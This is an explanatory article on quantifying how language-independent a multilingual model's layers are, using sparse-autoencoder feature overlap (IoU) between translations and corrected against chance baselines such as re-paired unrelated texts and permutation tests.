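# Measuring how language-independent a model's layers are: feature overlap across languages and the unrelated-text baseline

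## What it means for a layer to be language-independent, and how overlap is counted

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that predicts the next piece of text in many languages. It processes text through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that the previous one produced. A layer is language-independent to the extent that it responds to the same content in the same way, whatever the language. One way to measure this is to feed the model a text and its translation, list the features that each version activates at a given layer, and count how many are on both lists.

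In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. The model could use one internal representation of smallness for all three words or a separate one for each. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the alternatives as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side, or some cross-lingual core.

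### Three answers, and what each predicts

The choice is really between three options, which Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, list as competing hypotheses.

The model may keep separate representations for each language, so that French text passes through French features from the first layer to the last. It would then have to learn smallness, plurality and every other concept once per language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, point out that this wastes parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with learning one abstraction that serves many languages. That is a reason to expect sharing, but it doesn't establish that training produces it.

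The model may instead translate the input into English internally, process it in English and translate the result back. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe this as a data-efficient way for a model trained mostly on English to handle other languages. They studied Llama-2, Meta's open model family, whose training text was 89.70% English. A model trained mainly on another language would presumably use that language instead.

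The remaining option is a shared representation, in which "small", "petit" and "小" all activate the same features, and these features have no special tie to English or any other language.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate representations | Features differ by language | Features still differ by language | Features differ by language |
| Hidden English | Features differ by language | French and Chinese text activate the features that English text activates, and these features lead most directly to English words | Features of the output language take over |
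| Common representation | Features differ by language | Text in every language activates the same features, with no special tie to English words | Features of the output language take over |

The three disagree about the middle layers and differ little in the early and late columns. "Small" and "小" enter the model as different symbols, and the answers "large" and "大" have to leave it as different symbols, so some processing at both ends must be language-specific. Schut and colleagues describe a similar prevailing theory, in which these models first assemble pieces of text into meaningful units, then process those units, then select an output word.

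High feature overlap between languages is evidence against separate representations for each language, but it can't show whether the model uses a common representation or converts everything to English. If the model turned both French and Chinese text into English halfway through, French–Chinese overlap would rise in the middle layers, just as it would with a common representation. Distinguishing these two cases requires knowing how the shared features affect the output, or which output words the middle layers already make likely.

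Much of the literature ends up describing a mixture. Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 works with concepts, but that these lie closer to English than to other languages. Schut and colleagues argue more strongly for English, yet they find that nouns and verbs often pass through an English form while many grammatical words do not. The result also depends on the model. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that, with Chinese input, English dominates the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2, while BLOOM, another multilingual model, has a more varied mix of languages there. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues find a shared middle region even in a model they trained without any English.

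The parts of this mixture may also appear in order across layers. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, find a default English signal at intermediate layers, content one layer later, and the choice of output language later still. Whether there is one representation or three may therefore differ between a noun and an article, and between layer 16 and layer 24.

### From text to features

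Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 of them. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2, 8,192 in the largest). Each layer then adds something to each vector. Wendler and colleagues write the step as

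$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right),$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $j$. The function $f_j$ has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors inside the model are its activations. Since $f_j$ takes in all the earlier positions, the activation at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

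A single neuron, meaning one entry in such a vector, is a poor unit for comparing languages because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are especially awkward for a study of languages, because this one would count as common to English and Korean even though the overlap has nothing to do with meaning. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts.

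Researchers therefore train a second, auxiliary network to re-express a layer's activations in better units. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give its two equations for an activation $x$ with $N$ entries:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

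$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder in the upper line computes $M$ weighted sums of the activation, with $M$ much larger than $N$, and the ReLU function sets every negative sum to zero, which gives a list of $M$ strengths. The decoder in the lower line multiplies each strength by a fixed vector, one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ toward $x$ while keeping the strengths sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. Sparsity can be enforced by a penalty on the total strength, a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest values (Top-K), or a learned threshold for each feature below which the value drops to zero (JumpReLU).

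A feature is one of those decoder columns, a direction in the layer's activity, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses a separate dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B, with only about 10 to 20 features active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature fires on one recognisable kind of input, such as plural nouns or the idea of smallness. Many do, although Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concept of a feature is still fuzzy.

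Any feature count made with a sparse autoencoder has two limits. The reconstruction is never exact, and, as Qian and Scherrer note, an analysis of features misses whatever is in the remainder $x - \hat{x}$. The dictionary of features also depends on the text used to train it. Schut and colleagues chose not to use existing sparse autoencoders because most of those available were trained on English text. A dictionary with few features for Serbian spelling, for example, could make Serbian and English look more or less alike than they are inside the model.

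A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it takes the input of a layer's MLP and predicts the MLP's output, also using a sparse list of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sparse autoencoder applied to the running total $h_i^{(j)}$ describes everything the vector holds at that depth. A cross-layer transcoder describes what the MLPs compute, and a feature from an early layer can keep contributing to later layers without a new feature having to fire. The way overlap changes with depth may therefore differ between the two methods, even in the same model.

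### Counting the overlap

The active set of a text at a layer is the set of features that fire on it there. Karne writes it as

$$F_\ell(s) = \{\, i : a_i^{(\ell)}(s) > 0 \,\},$$

that is, all features $i$ whose strength at layer $\ell$ on text $s$ is above zero. Others set the bar elsewhere: an earlier experiment, in Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, required a strength above 0.1. A higher bar leaves a smaller set, so the cutoff is part of the measurement.

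A dictionary produces a separate list of feature strengths for every token in a text. Matching a text and its translation token by token isn't feasible, because languages split words into tokens differently. In the word lists that Wendler and colleagues built, every Chinese word was a single token (they had selected for this), but only 13% of the Russian words were. Researchers therefore reduce each text to one active set. Both of Karne's experiments use only the last token, while Lindsey and colleagues include a feature if it fires anywhere in the paragraph. Another option is to average each feature's activity over all tokens.

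With two active sets $A$ and $B$ in hand, the standard score is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

The IoU runs from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. If an English sentence activates 20 features at some layer and its French translation activates 25, with 15 features in common, the union has 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 features and the IoU is 15/30 = 0.50.

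In this example, 75% of the English features and 60% of the French ones are shared, but the IoU is only 0.50. IoU is lower than either percentage because its denominator includes the unshared features of both languages. If two sets are the same size and share a fraction $s$ of their members, their IoU is $s/(2-s)$. Sharing half of each set therefore gives an IoU of only 0.33, and an IoU of 0.50 requires sharing two thirds.

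Scores for single pairs of texts are also coarse when the feature sets are small. With 15 features in each set, going from 10 shared features to 11 raises the IoU from 0.50 to 0.58. A single sentence pair is therefore weak evidence, and published figures are averages over many pairs. Karne's earlier experiment used 30 sentence pairs per comparison, and the later one used 300.

A less visible problem is that IoU has a ceiling whenever the sets differ in size. Let the English text activate 20 features and the translation 40. Even if all 20 English features fire on the translation, the union has 40 members and the score stops at 20/40 = 0.50. In general,

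$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) \le \frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}.$$

For the sets of 20 and 25 above, the highest possible IoU is 0.80. So an IoU of 0.50 can reflect rather different findings about a layer. The two texts may each have many features of their own, or one text's active set may completely contain the other's.

The one-sided share, $|A \cap B|/|A|$, is the fraction of the features active on text $A$ that are also active on text $B$, and it distinguishes the two cases. When all 20 features active on the English text are among the 40 active on the translation, the share is 1.00 from the English side and 0.50 from the other. When the texts activate 20 and 25 features and have 15 in common, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60. However, the share can be high simply because $B$ is large. If the translation activated every feature in the dictionary, the English-side share would be 1.00 for any English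 text. It therefore makes sense to report the share in both directions, along with the sizes of the sets.

How much the ceiling matters depends on the design. A Top-K dictionary read at the last token yields sets of at most $K$ features, normally exactly $K$, so the sizes match and the ceiling disappears. Brinkmann and colleagues avoid it by computing IoU over the 32 most influential features for a grammatical concept in each language. The ceiling is most likely to matter when a feature counts as active if it fires on any token. Features then have more chances to fire in a language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces, so that language's active sets may grow for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

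### Shared features and shared layers

A feature is shared if it fires on the same content in several languages, and language-specific if it fires mostly on text in one language. Deng and colleagues find language-specific features in several open models. A layer can contain both kinds, and a single sentence can activate both at once, so a layer's language-independence is a matter of proportion. In the worked example, the French sentence activates 15 features that the English one also activates and 10 that it does not. Some of those 10 might respond to French spelling, and one might fire whenever the text is French.

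The antonym prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku show why a model would need both shared and language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues find shared features for oppositeness and smallness, alongside others that track the quotation's language. Without the language-tracking features, the model would have no way to select "大" over "large". Calling a layer language-independent therefore means that shared features make up much of its activity, and how much is enough is partly a matter of convention.

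Some of the 15 common features may be there because both sentences are about a small house. Others may fire on nearly every sentence in either language, and IoU counts both kinds alike. To judge whether an IoU of 0.50 is high, we need to compare it with the IoU for unrelated text. In the earlier of his two experiments, Karne gave the smallest Gemma 3 model the same Serbian sentences in Latin and in Cyrillic letters, and the average IoU was 0.50. For unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script, it was about 0.42.

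## Why texts with nothing in common still share features

A score of 0.42 for two unrelated sentences needs an explanation, because by the simplest calculation they should share almost no features. The amount of chance overlap depends mainly on how unevenly features fire and how much text goes into each active set.

### If every feature fired equally often

If one text activates $a$ of a dictionary's $M$ features at random and an unrelated text activates $b$ at random, each feature active on the first text has a $b/M$ chance of being active on the second. The two texts therefore share $ab/M$ active features on average.

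In Karne's later experiment on Gemma-3-27B, a text activated an average of 22.4 of the 16,384 features at layer 31. Two random sets of 22 features would share 22 × 22 / 16,384 ≈ 0.03 features on average, so only about one pair of texts in 34 would have any feature in common. The union would hold almost 44 features, so the expected IoU is 0.03/44, or about 0.0007.

Karne measured an average overlap of 0.13 for unrelated texts, nearly 200 times what equal firing rates would predict. Two sets of 22 features reach that score when they share five (5/39 = 0.13), and random draws would produce five shared features less than once in ten billion pairs. Features therefore don't all fire at the same rate. Assuming that they do also gives a misleading baseline, because a translation overlap of 0.05 would be 70 times chance but still well below the average for unrelated texts.

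Ecologists ran into the same problem long ago, since they use the Jaccard index to compare the sites where two species live. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that if one species occupies each site with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, independently, the expected index is

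$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IoU}] = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}.$$

When both probabilities equal $q$, this becomes $q/(2-q)$. Putting in $q$ = 22/16,384 gives 0.0007 again.

The standard test expects an index of 0.33 for unrelated species. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* (Mainali, Bewick and colleagues, 2017) explains that this value assumes each species occupies half of all sites, in which case the formula gives 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Two widespread species can therefore look positively associated merely because both live in many places, and two rare ones can look as if they avoid each other. For the same reason, no single number can serve as the chance level for features.

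In this analogy, texts are species and features are sites. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind the usual chance calculation, including that a species is equally likely to settle at any site. The calculation therefore accounts for how many features each text activates, but it assumes that a text is equally likely to activate any feature.

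### A few common features produce most of the overlap

Now let feature $i$ fire on a text with its own probability $p_i$. Two unrelated texts behave like two independent draws, so feature $i$ fires on both with probability $p_i^2$ and on at least one with probability $2p_i - p_i^2$. Adding these up over the dictionary gives the expected intersection and the expected union, and their ratio approximates the expected IoU:

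$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IoU}] \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i \left(2p_i - p_i^2\right)}.$$

The square in the numerator makes common features count for far more than rare ones. A feature that fires on half of all texts adds 0.25 to the expected intersection, as much as 250,000 features that each fire on one text in a thousand.

In every row of the following table a text activates 22 of 16,384 features on average. Only the distribution of firing rates changes.

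| Firing rates | Features shared by two unrelated texts | Expected IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All features fire equally often | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
| 100 features fire on a tenth of texts, the rest rarely | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 20 features fire on half of texts, the rest rarely | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| 5 features fire on every text, the rest rarely | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| A feature's rate is inversely proportional to its rank | 4.0 | 0.10 |

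Five always-active features out of 22 are thus enough to explain the 0.13 measured for Gemma, but twenty features that each fire half the time would give the same average. The difference would show in individual pairs of texts. The five always-active features would give five matches in every pair, whereas the twenty half-time features would typically give between about 3 and 7, for an IoU between 0.07 and 0.19.

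The last row is probably the most realistic. It follows Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Under this distribution, about 7 of the 22 features that a typical text activates are among the twenty most common, and those twenty account for 94% of the expected overlap.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that features follow such a pattern. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on document-search models, allowing 16 active features per token. When they pooled the features over whole documents, the number of documents in which each feature appeared was approximately Zipfian. Search models are built for a different task from chat models, so the exact shape may not carry over to chat models.

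The distribution is even steeper for image models. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports that between 0.25% and 1.83% of the active features fire in more than half of all images, and compares them to stop words such as "the" and "of". Language models may well differ from image models, but only a few such features are needed. Twenty features that each fire half the time would be enough to produce an IoU of 0.13, and they would make up only 0.12% of Karne's dictionary.

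### What the common features respond to

Unrelated texts may share some features because of how an experiment is designed. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one, matched for length, from the same benchmark of news, instructional and travel prose. He then recorded which features were active at the last token, usually a full stop. Features that respond to sentence-final punctuation, or to edited factual prose in general, would be active for both sentences in nearly every pair.

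The most detailed study of frequent features is by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and they examined the dense features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Several groups have recognisable functions:

- Position features track the distance from the start of the input, the paragraph or the sentence. The paragraph and sentence versions are prominent before layer 10, and the version for the whole input appears throughout the model.
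- Word-class features, mainly in the early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".
- Confidence features affect how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
- Letter features, dense only in the final layer, raise or lower the probability of every next token that begins with a given letter.

None of these depends on a text's subject, but some dense features in the middle layers do. They fire over long stretches and seem to mark whichever topic is current. One tracked facts about casinos in one passage and healthcare in another. If such a feature fires on two unrelated texts, IoU counts a match even though the feature represents something different in each.

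Position features turn up in other models too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) finds the same two densest features in GPT-2 small across dictionaries of various sizes and training methods. One is stronger later in the input and active on about 40% of tokens, while the other is stronger earlier and active on about 35%. A repetition feature, active on about 20% of tokens, also recurs across the dictionaries.

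There is good evidence that dense features reflect frequent signals in the model, not a fault in the dictionaries, and that the chance level will stay well above zero even with better dictionaries. Sun and colleagues deleted the directions that dense features span from the model's layer 25 activations, then trained a new dictionary on what remained. It had far fewer dense features than the original. When they instead deleted an equal number of directions belonging to non-dense features, the new dictionary learned dense features again. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense features either.

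Sun and colleagues can explain less than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. They also didn't compare languages. A feature for position in the sentence could plausibly fire in Russian as it does in English, but a feature that favours words beginning with R depends on the alphabet.

Dense features often come in opposed pairs, with one feature for each end of the same direction. Usually at most one of the two fires at a given token. If each fires on half of all texts, two unrelated texts compared at one token each will have the same one active about half the time. With any-token pooling, all but very short texts are likely to activate both, so the pair adds two shared features to almost every comparison.

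Even features that seem to be about content fire on unrelated text more often than one might expect. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had automatically written labels describing a topic. On an unrelated English sentence, these features still fired 22% of the time at layer 16 and 5.5% of the time at layer 53. If all features fired equally often, the figure would be 0.13%. The selection favours features that fire often, because they are more likely to fire on both the sentence and its paraphrase, but IoU also gives these features extra weight.

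Raising the cutoff for counting a feature as active would probably not remove much of this overlap. At layer 31, the median active feature in Karne's data fires at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features are within 10% of their thresholds. These figures cover all active features, though, and those shared by unrelated texts could be weaker than the rest.

### Longer texts share more

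With last-token pooling, a feature has one chance to enter the active set. With any-token pooling it has as many chances as the text has tokens. If a feature fires on each token with probability $r$, independently of the other tokens, the probability that it fires somewhere in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$q = 1 - (1-r)^T.$$

For $r$ = 0.01, this gives $q$ = 0.10 for 10 tokens, 0.63 for 100 and 0.95 for 300. If every feature behaves this way, the expected IoU of two unrelated texts is $q/(2-q)$, or 0.05, 0.46 and 0.91 at these lengths. Two 300-token texts would have nearly identical sets of active features even if their meanings had nothing in common.

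A rate of 1% for every feature is high, since a dictionary of 16,384 features would then have 164 active per token, compared with about 22 in Karne's data. In the next table, the rates vary but the tokens are still independent.

| Firing rate per token | Active features per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every feature | 164 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 0.13% for every feature | 22 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
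| Zipfian | 22 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The chance level rises with length in every row, though by very different amounts. Under Zipfian rates it starts high because a few features fire almost everywhere, then climbs slowly because each additional token also brings in rare features that the other text lacks. Length therefore affects how to read the paragraph scores of Lindsey and colleagues. It may also matter for single sentences, since Karne found that max pooling, which keeps each value's maximum over the tokens, pushed overlap close to 1.0. That is higher than the chance level in any row for texts of 25 to 50 tokens, so independent firing can't fully explain it.

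Because real tokens are not independent, the formula can overstate or understate chance overlap. A feature for a topic tends to fire many times in the few texts about that topic and never in the others. It therefore appears in fewer texts than its per-token rate suggests, and the formula overstates its contribution to chance overlap. The formula understates the contribution of a feature for the start of a sentence. If sentences are 25 tokens long, this feature fires on 4% of tokens, and the formula gives it a 64% chance of appearing in a 25-token sentence, although it appears in every one.

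Dense features appear in nearly all texts, even short ones. Under the same independence assumption, a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, the minimum to count as dense, appears in 96% of 30-token texts.

### Comparing layers, models and language pairs

The chance level also depends on the number of active features per token, which researchers can choose when they train or select a dictionary. Whether activating more features raises or lowers the chance overlap depends on the firing rates. If all features fire equally often, activating twice as many roughly doubles the overlap. If five features are always active and the others rarely match, larger sets lower the overlap because they dilute the five matches. The expected IoU is then about $5/(2k-5)$ for sets of size $k$, or 0.33 for sets of 10, 0.14 for sets of 20 and 0.03 for sets of 100. The overlap may still rise if the additional features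 are also common.

Even within a single model, the number of active features can differ between the dictionaries of its layers. If one of Karne's layers had 10 active features and another had 20, the two ends of his range, and five were always active in both, the layers' chance levels would differ by more than a factor of two. In a plot of raw IoU against depth, that difference could look like a change in how language-independent the layers are.

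The number of dense features also varies with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues find that it is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and higher in the last two layers. Translation overlap should fall in those last layers. If the extra dense features fire in both languages, they would raise the chance level of overlap in those layers and hide part of the fall. If they are specific to one alphabet, like some of the letter features, they could exaggerate the fall for texts in different scripts.

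Wider dictionaries should lower the chance overlap. If all features fired equally often, a dictionary sixteen times as wide, with the same number of active features, would have one sixteenth of the chance overlap. The actual drop should be smaller because some features fire more often than others. When Karne repeated his comparisons with a dictionary of that width, the overlap scores fell and the curves kept nearly the same shape.

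The likely mechanism is feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. If a feature that fires on 16% of texts splits into four that each fire on 4% and never together, its contribution to the expected number of shared features falls from 0.0256 to 0.0064. However, the common position features in GPT-2 small reappear in dictionaries of different sizes, and the contribution of such features doesn't shrink as long as they don't split.

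Languages differ in firing rates too. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ on texts in one language and $p'_i$ on texts in another, the expected IoU of unrelated texts becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IoU}] \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i\,p'_i}{\sum_i \left(p_i + p'_i - p_i\,p'_i\right)}.$$

Suppose that each text activates 22 features. Five of them are active on every text, and three more are active on every French text but never on English ones. Two unrelated French texts then share eight of the 36 distinct features they activate between them, for a score of 0.22. An unrelated French and English text share five of 39, for a score of 0.13. Features specific to a script would also raise the overlap between unrelated texts written in that script, so the chance level for English and French may differ from that for English and Russian.

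With any-token pooling, differences in tokenization add to this. The Gemma-3 tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per word for Karne's English sentences and 2.26 for the same sentences in Serbian Cyrillic. A 50-word text would therefore have about 62 tokens in English and 113 in Serbian. If every feature fires on 1% of tokens in both languages, Chung and colleagues' formula gives the following chance levels:

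| Two unrelated 50-word texts | Expected IoU |
|---|---|
| English and English | 0.30 |
| English and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.38 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.51 |

The last pair scores highest only because it has the most tokens.

Last-token pooling should avoid this particular problem, and Karne's data suggest that it does. He compared 300 Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters. The difference in token count explained about 3% of the variation in overlap and had no detectable relation to the size of the active sets.

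An overlap score can mislead researchers who ignore how the chance level varies. In ecology, a 2022 paper by Mainali and colleagues shows that a Jaccard index of 0.6 can indicate a strong positive or a strong negative association between two common species, depending on how common they are. Likewise, with 1% firing rates, a feature IoU of 0.6 would be far above chance for the 10-token texts (0.05) and far below it for the 300-token texts (0.91).

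The same paper reanalyses a survey of plants on 16 islands of the Tuscan Archipelago, which compared each island's species in two historical periods. Turnover between the periods appeared to increase with the number of species on the island when measured with the Jaccard index, but it decreased when measured with an index that corrects for how common the species are. A trend in raw IoU across layers could also reverse under a similar correction if the number or the firing rates of the active features change with depth.

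Picking the layer with the highest overlap adds another bias. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the maximum of many comparisons exceeds their average even when there is no real difference between them, and that this excess grows with the number of comparisons. If all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B had the same true overlap and independent measurement errors, the highest measured overlap would exceed the true value by about 2.3 standard errors.

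If scores for individual pairs vary by about 0.06, as in the example with twenty half-time features, this excess is roughly 0.01 when each layer's score averages 300 pairs and 0.06 when it averages five. Errors in neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated, which makes the real excess smaller, but a peak in a study with few texts may still be partly noise.

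## Choosing a baseline and correcting the score for it

The overlap expected by chance varies across layers and language pairs, so researchers have to measure it on comparison texts. Their choice of texts affects how to interpret a high overlap between translations.

### What each baseline holds fixed

If the comparison pairs share a property with the translation pairs, that property can't explain why the translations overlap more. The main baseline options differ in how many properties they rule out as explanations.

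| Baseline | Same as in the translation pairs | What a higher translation overlap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature sets | Number of active features | The texts don't activate features uniformly at random |
| Unrelated texts in one language | Firing rates in that language | Shared content affects the active set more than a shared language does |
| Unrelated texts in the same language pair | Firing rates in both languages | Translations have something in common that unrelated texts lack |
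| The same, matched for length | Firing rates and text length | The difference isn't due to length |
| The same, matched for topic | Firing rates and topic | Translations share more than a topic |
| Untrained model with random weights | The texts and their tokens | Training produced the additional overlap |

Random feature sets are a weak baseline because they overlap very little. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) applies one shared dictionary to several language models and compares the 32 most active features of two models at the same position in a text. The average IoU is about 0.60, against a "random overlap" of about 0.001, which is roughly what uniform draws from a dictionary of 16,000 to 30,000 features would give. Two unrelated positions would probably share far more features than that, so the 600-fold gap overstates the agreement.

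A study of slang shows how far the two kinds of chance can differ. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) ranked the 131,072 features of a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT by how much more often each fires on slang than on literal usage. They ranked them separately for English, Hebrew and Russian and kept the top 100 each time. Nine features appeared on all three lists at layer 9, and ten did at layer 20.

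Three sets of 100 features drawn uniformly from 131,072 would share 100³/131,072² ≈ 0.00006 features on average. Kialy and colleagues instead shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language and ranked the features again, which leaves every feature's overall firing rate unchanged. The three lists then shared an average of 0.74 features, more than 10,000 times the uniform value. The highest count in 10,000 shuffles was 7, so the observed overlap of 9 or 10 features is still above chance, but by much less than under the uniform baseline.

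A baseline from unrelated texts in a single language can be too high. In the invented example with French and English texts, two unrelated French texts scored 0.22, and a French text and an unrelated English text scored 0.13. A translation overlap of 0.18 would then be above chance for that language pair but below the overlap of the two unrelated French texts. The 0.13 is the right baseline for testing whether the layer responds to shared content at all. Comparing the translation overlap with 0.22 instead shows whether content or language has the larger effect on the active set.

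An untrained model controls for overlap that comes from the texts themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They fitted new sparse autoencoders to the activations, had a language model describe a sample of the features, and checked how well the descriptions predicted where each feature activates. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

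The random networks' features were simpler, though. At every depth they tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network has learned nothing about translation, so any excess overlap in its features between an English text and the French version should come mostly from tokens that appear in both, such as "2019" or "Paris". Heap and colleagues did not compare languages, but their set-up could provide this control.

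The random network needs its own dictionary and its own unrelated-text baseline. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports only small similarity between features from a randomised Pythia-70m and those from the original, so one can compare the two networks' scores but can't match up their features. With last-token pooling there might be little to measure, because most sentences end in a full stop, and a network whose features respond to single tokens would activate almost the same features for all of them.

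### Re-pairing the translations

The simplest way to get unrelated texts in the right language pair is to reuse the translations. Computing the IoU of each of $n$ English texts with each of their $n$ French translations gives an $n \times n$ table. The $n$ diagonal entries come from translation pairs, and their average is the translation overlap $J$. The other $n(n-1)$ entries come from mismatched pairs, and their average is the unrelated-text baseline $J_0$. With 300 texts there are 89,700 mismatched pairs.

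Both averages use the same active sets, so set sizes, firing rates and tokens per word can't differ between them. The 89,700 pairs carry less information than that many independent ones would, because each text appears in 299 of them. A confidence interval for $J_0$ should therefore come from resampling texts and recomputing the table.

Random re-pairing breaks the match in length between paired texts. A long text has a long translation, but many of its mismatched partners are short. Suppose that half of the texts have 50 tokens and half have 150, that every feature fires on 1% of tokens, and that a feature counts if it fires on any token. Unrelated texts of equal length would then have an average IoU of 0.44, while random re-pairing would give 0.40. Translations would appear to have an excess overlap of 0.04 even if the layer's features did not depend on meaning.

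The solution is to re-pair texts only within groups of similar length. Karne achieves much the same by pairing each sentence with an unrelated one whose length differs by at most three words.

Grouping by topic works in the same way. An English sentence about an election would get a French partner from a different election story, and any remaining excess overlap would have to come from something more specific than the topic. Ordinary re-pairing already matches some sentences by topic by chance. About 30% of Karne's sentences concern travel and 26% science and technology, so a random partner would fall in the same broad category roughly one time in five. If a dataset contains several sentences from one article, some supposedly unrelated pairs will be closely related, which raises the baseline and makes the correction too severe.

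### Testing the overlap against shuffled pairs

Some excess of $J$ over $J_0$ could be luck, especially with few texts. Gröger and colleagues give a general test that works for any similarity score computed on paired items. For feature overlap at one layer, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the observed score $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$, the average IoU of the $n$ translation pairs.
2. Put the translations in a random order, so that nearly every text gets the wrong partner, and compute the average again. Repeat this $K$ times to get the shuffled scores $s^{(1)}, \ldots, s^{(K)}$.
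3. Sort the observed score and the shuffled scores together. For an error rate $\alpha$, the critical value $\tau$ is the entry at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1) \rceil$ from the bottom. With $K$ = 200 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
4. Compute the p-value from the number of shuffled scores that reach the observed one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

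5. Rescale the part of the observed score that lies above the critical value:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the texts had no relation to their supposed translations, the true order would be another random order, and the observed score would be equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so it would exceed $\tau$ at most 5% of the time. The highest possible score, $s_{\max}$, is 1 for IoU. The division in the last step keeps a perfect overlap at 1, whereas only subtracting $\tau$ would lower it.

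Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For feature overlap, this takes almost no extra computation, because the $n \times n$ table already contains the IoU for every possible pairing.

Karne's averages can be used to show how the number of texts affects the calibrated score. English and Russian sentences had an average overlap of 0.39 when they had the same meaning and 0.13 when they were unrelated. If the scores of individual unrelated pairs vary by about 0.06, then with 300 texts $\tau$ is about 0.14 and the calibrated score is 0.29. With the same averages and five texts, $\tau$ would be about 0.29 and the calibrated score about 0.15.

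The drop occurs mainly because a random order pairs one text, on average, with its own translation. One correct pair hardly matters among 300 texts, but with five texts, about one order in eleven pairs three or more with their own translations, and those orders raise the critical value. Five texts also have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall much below 1/120, or about 0.008, however strong the overlap is.

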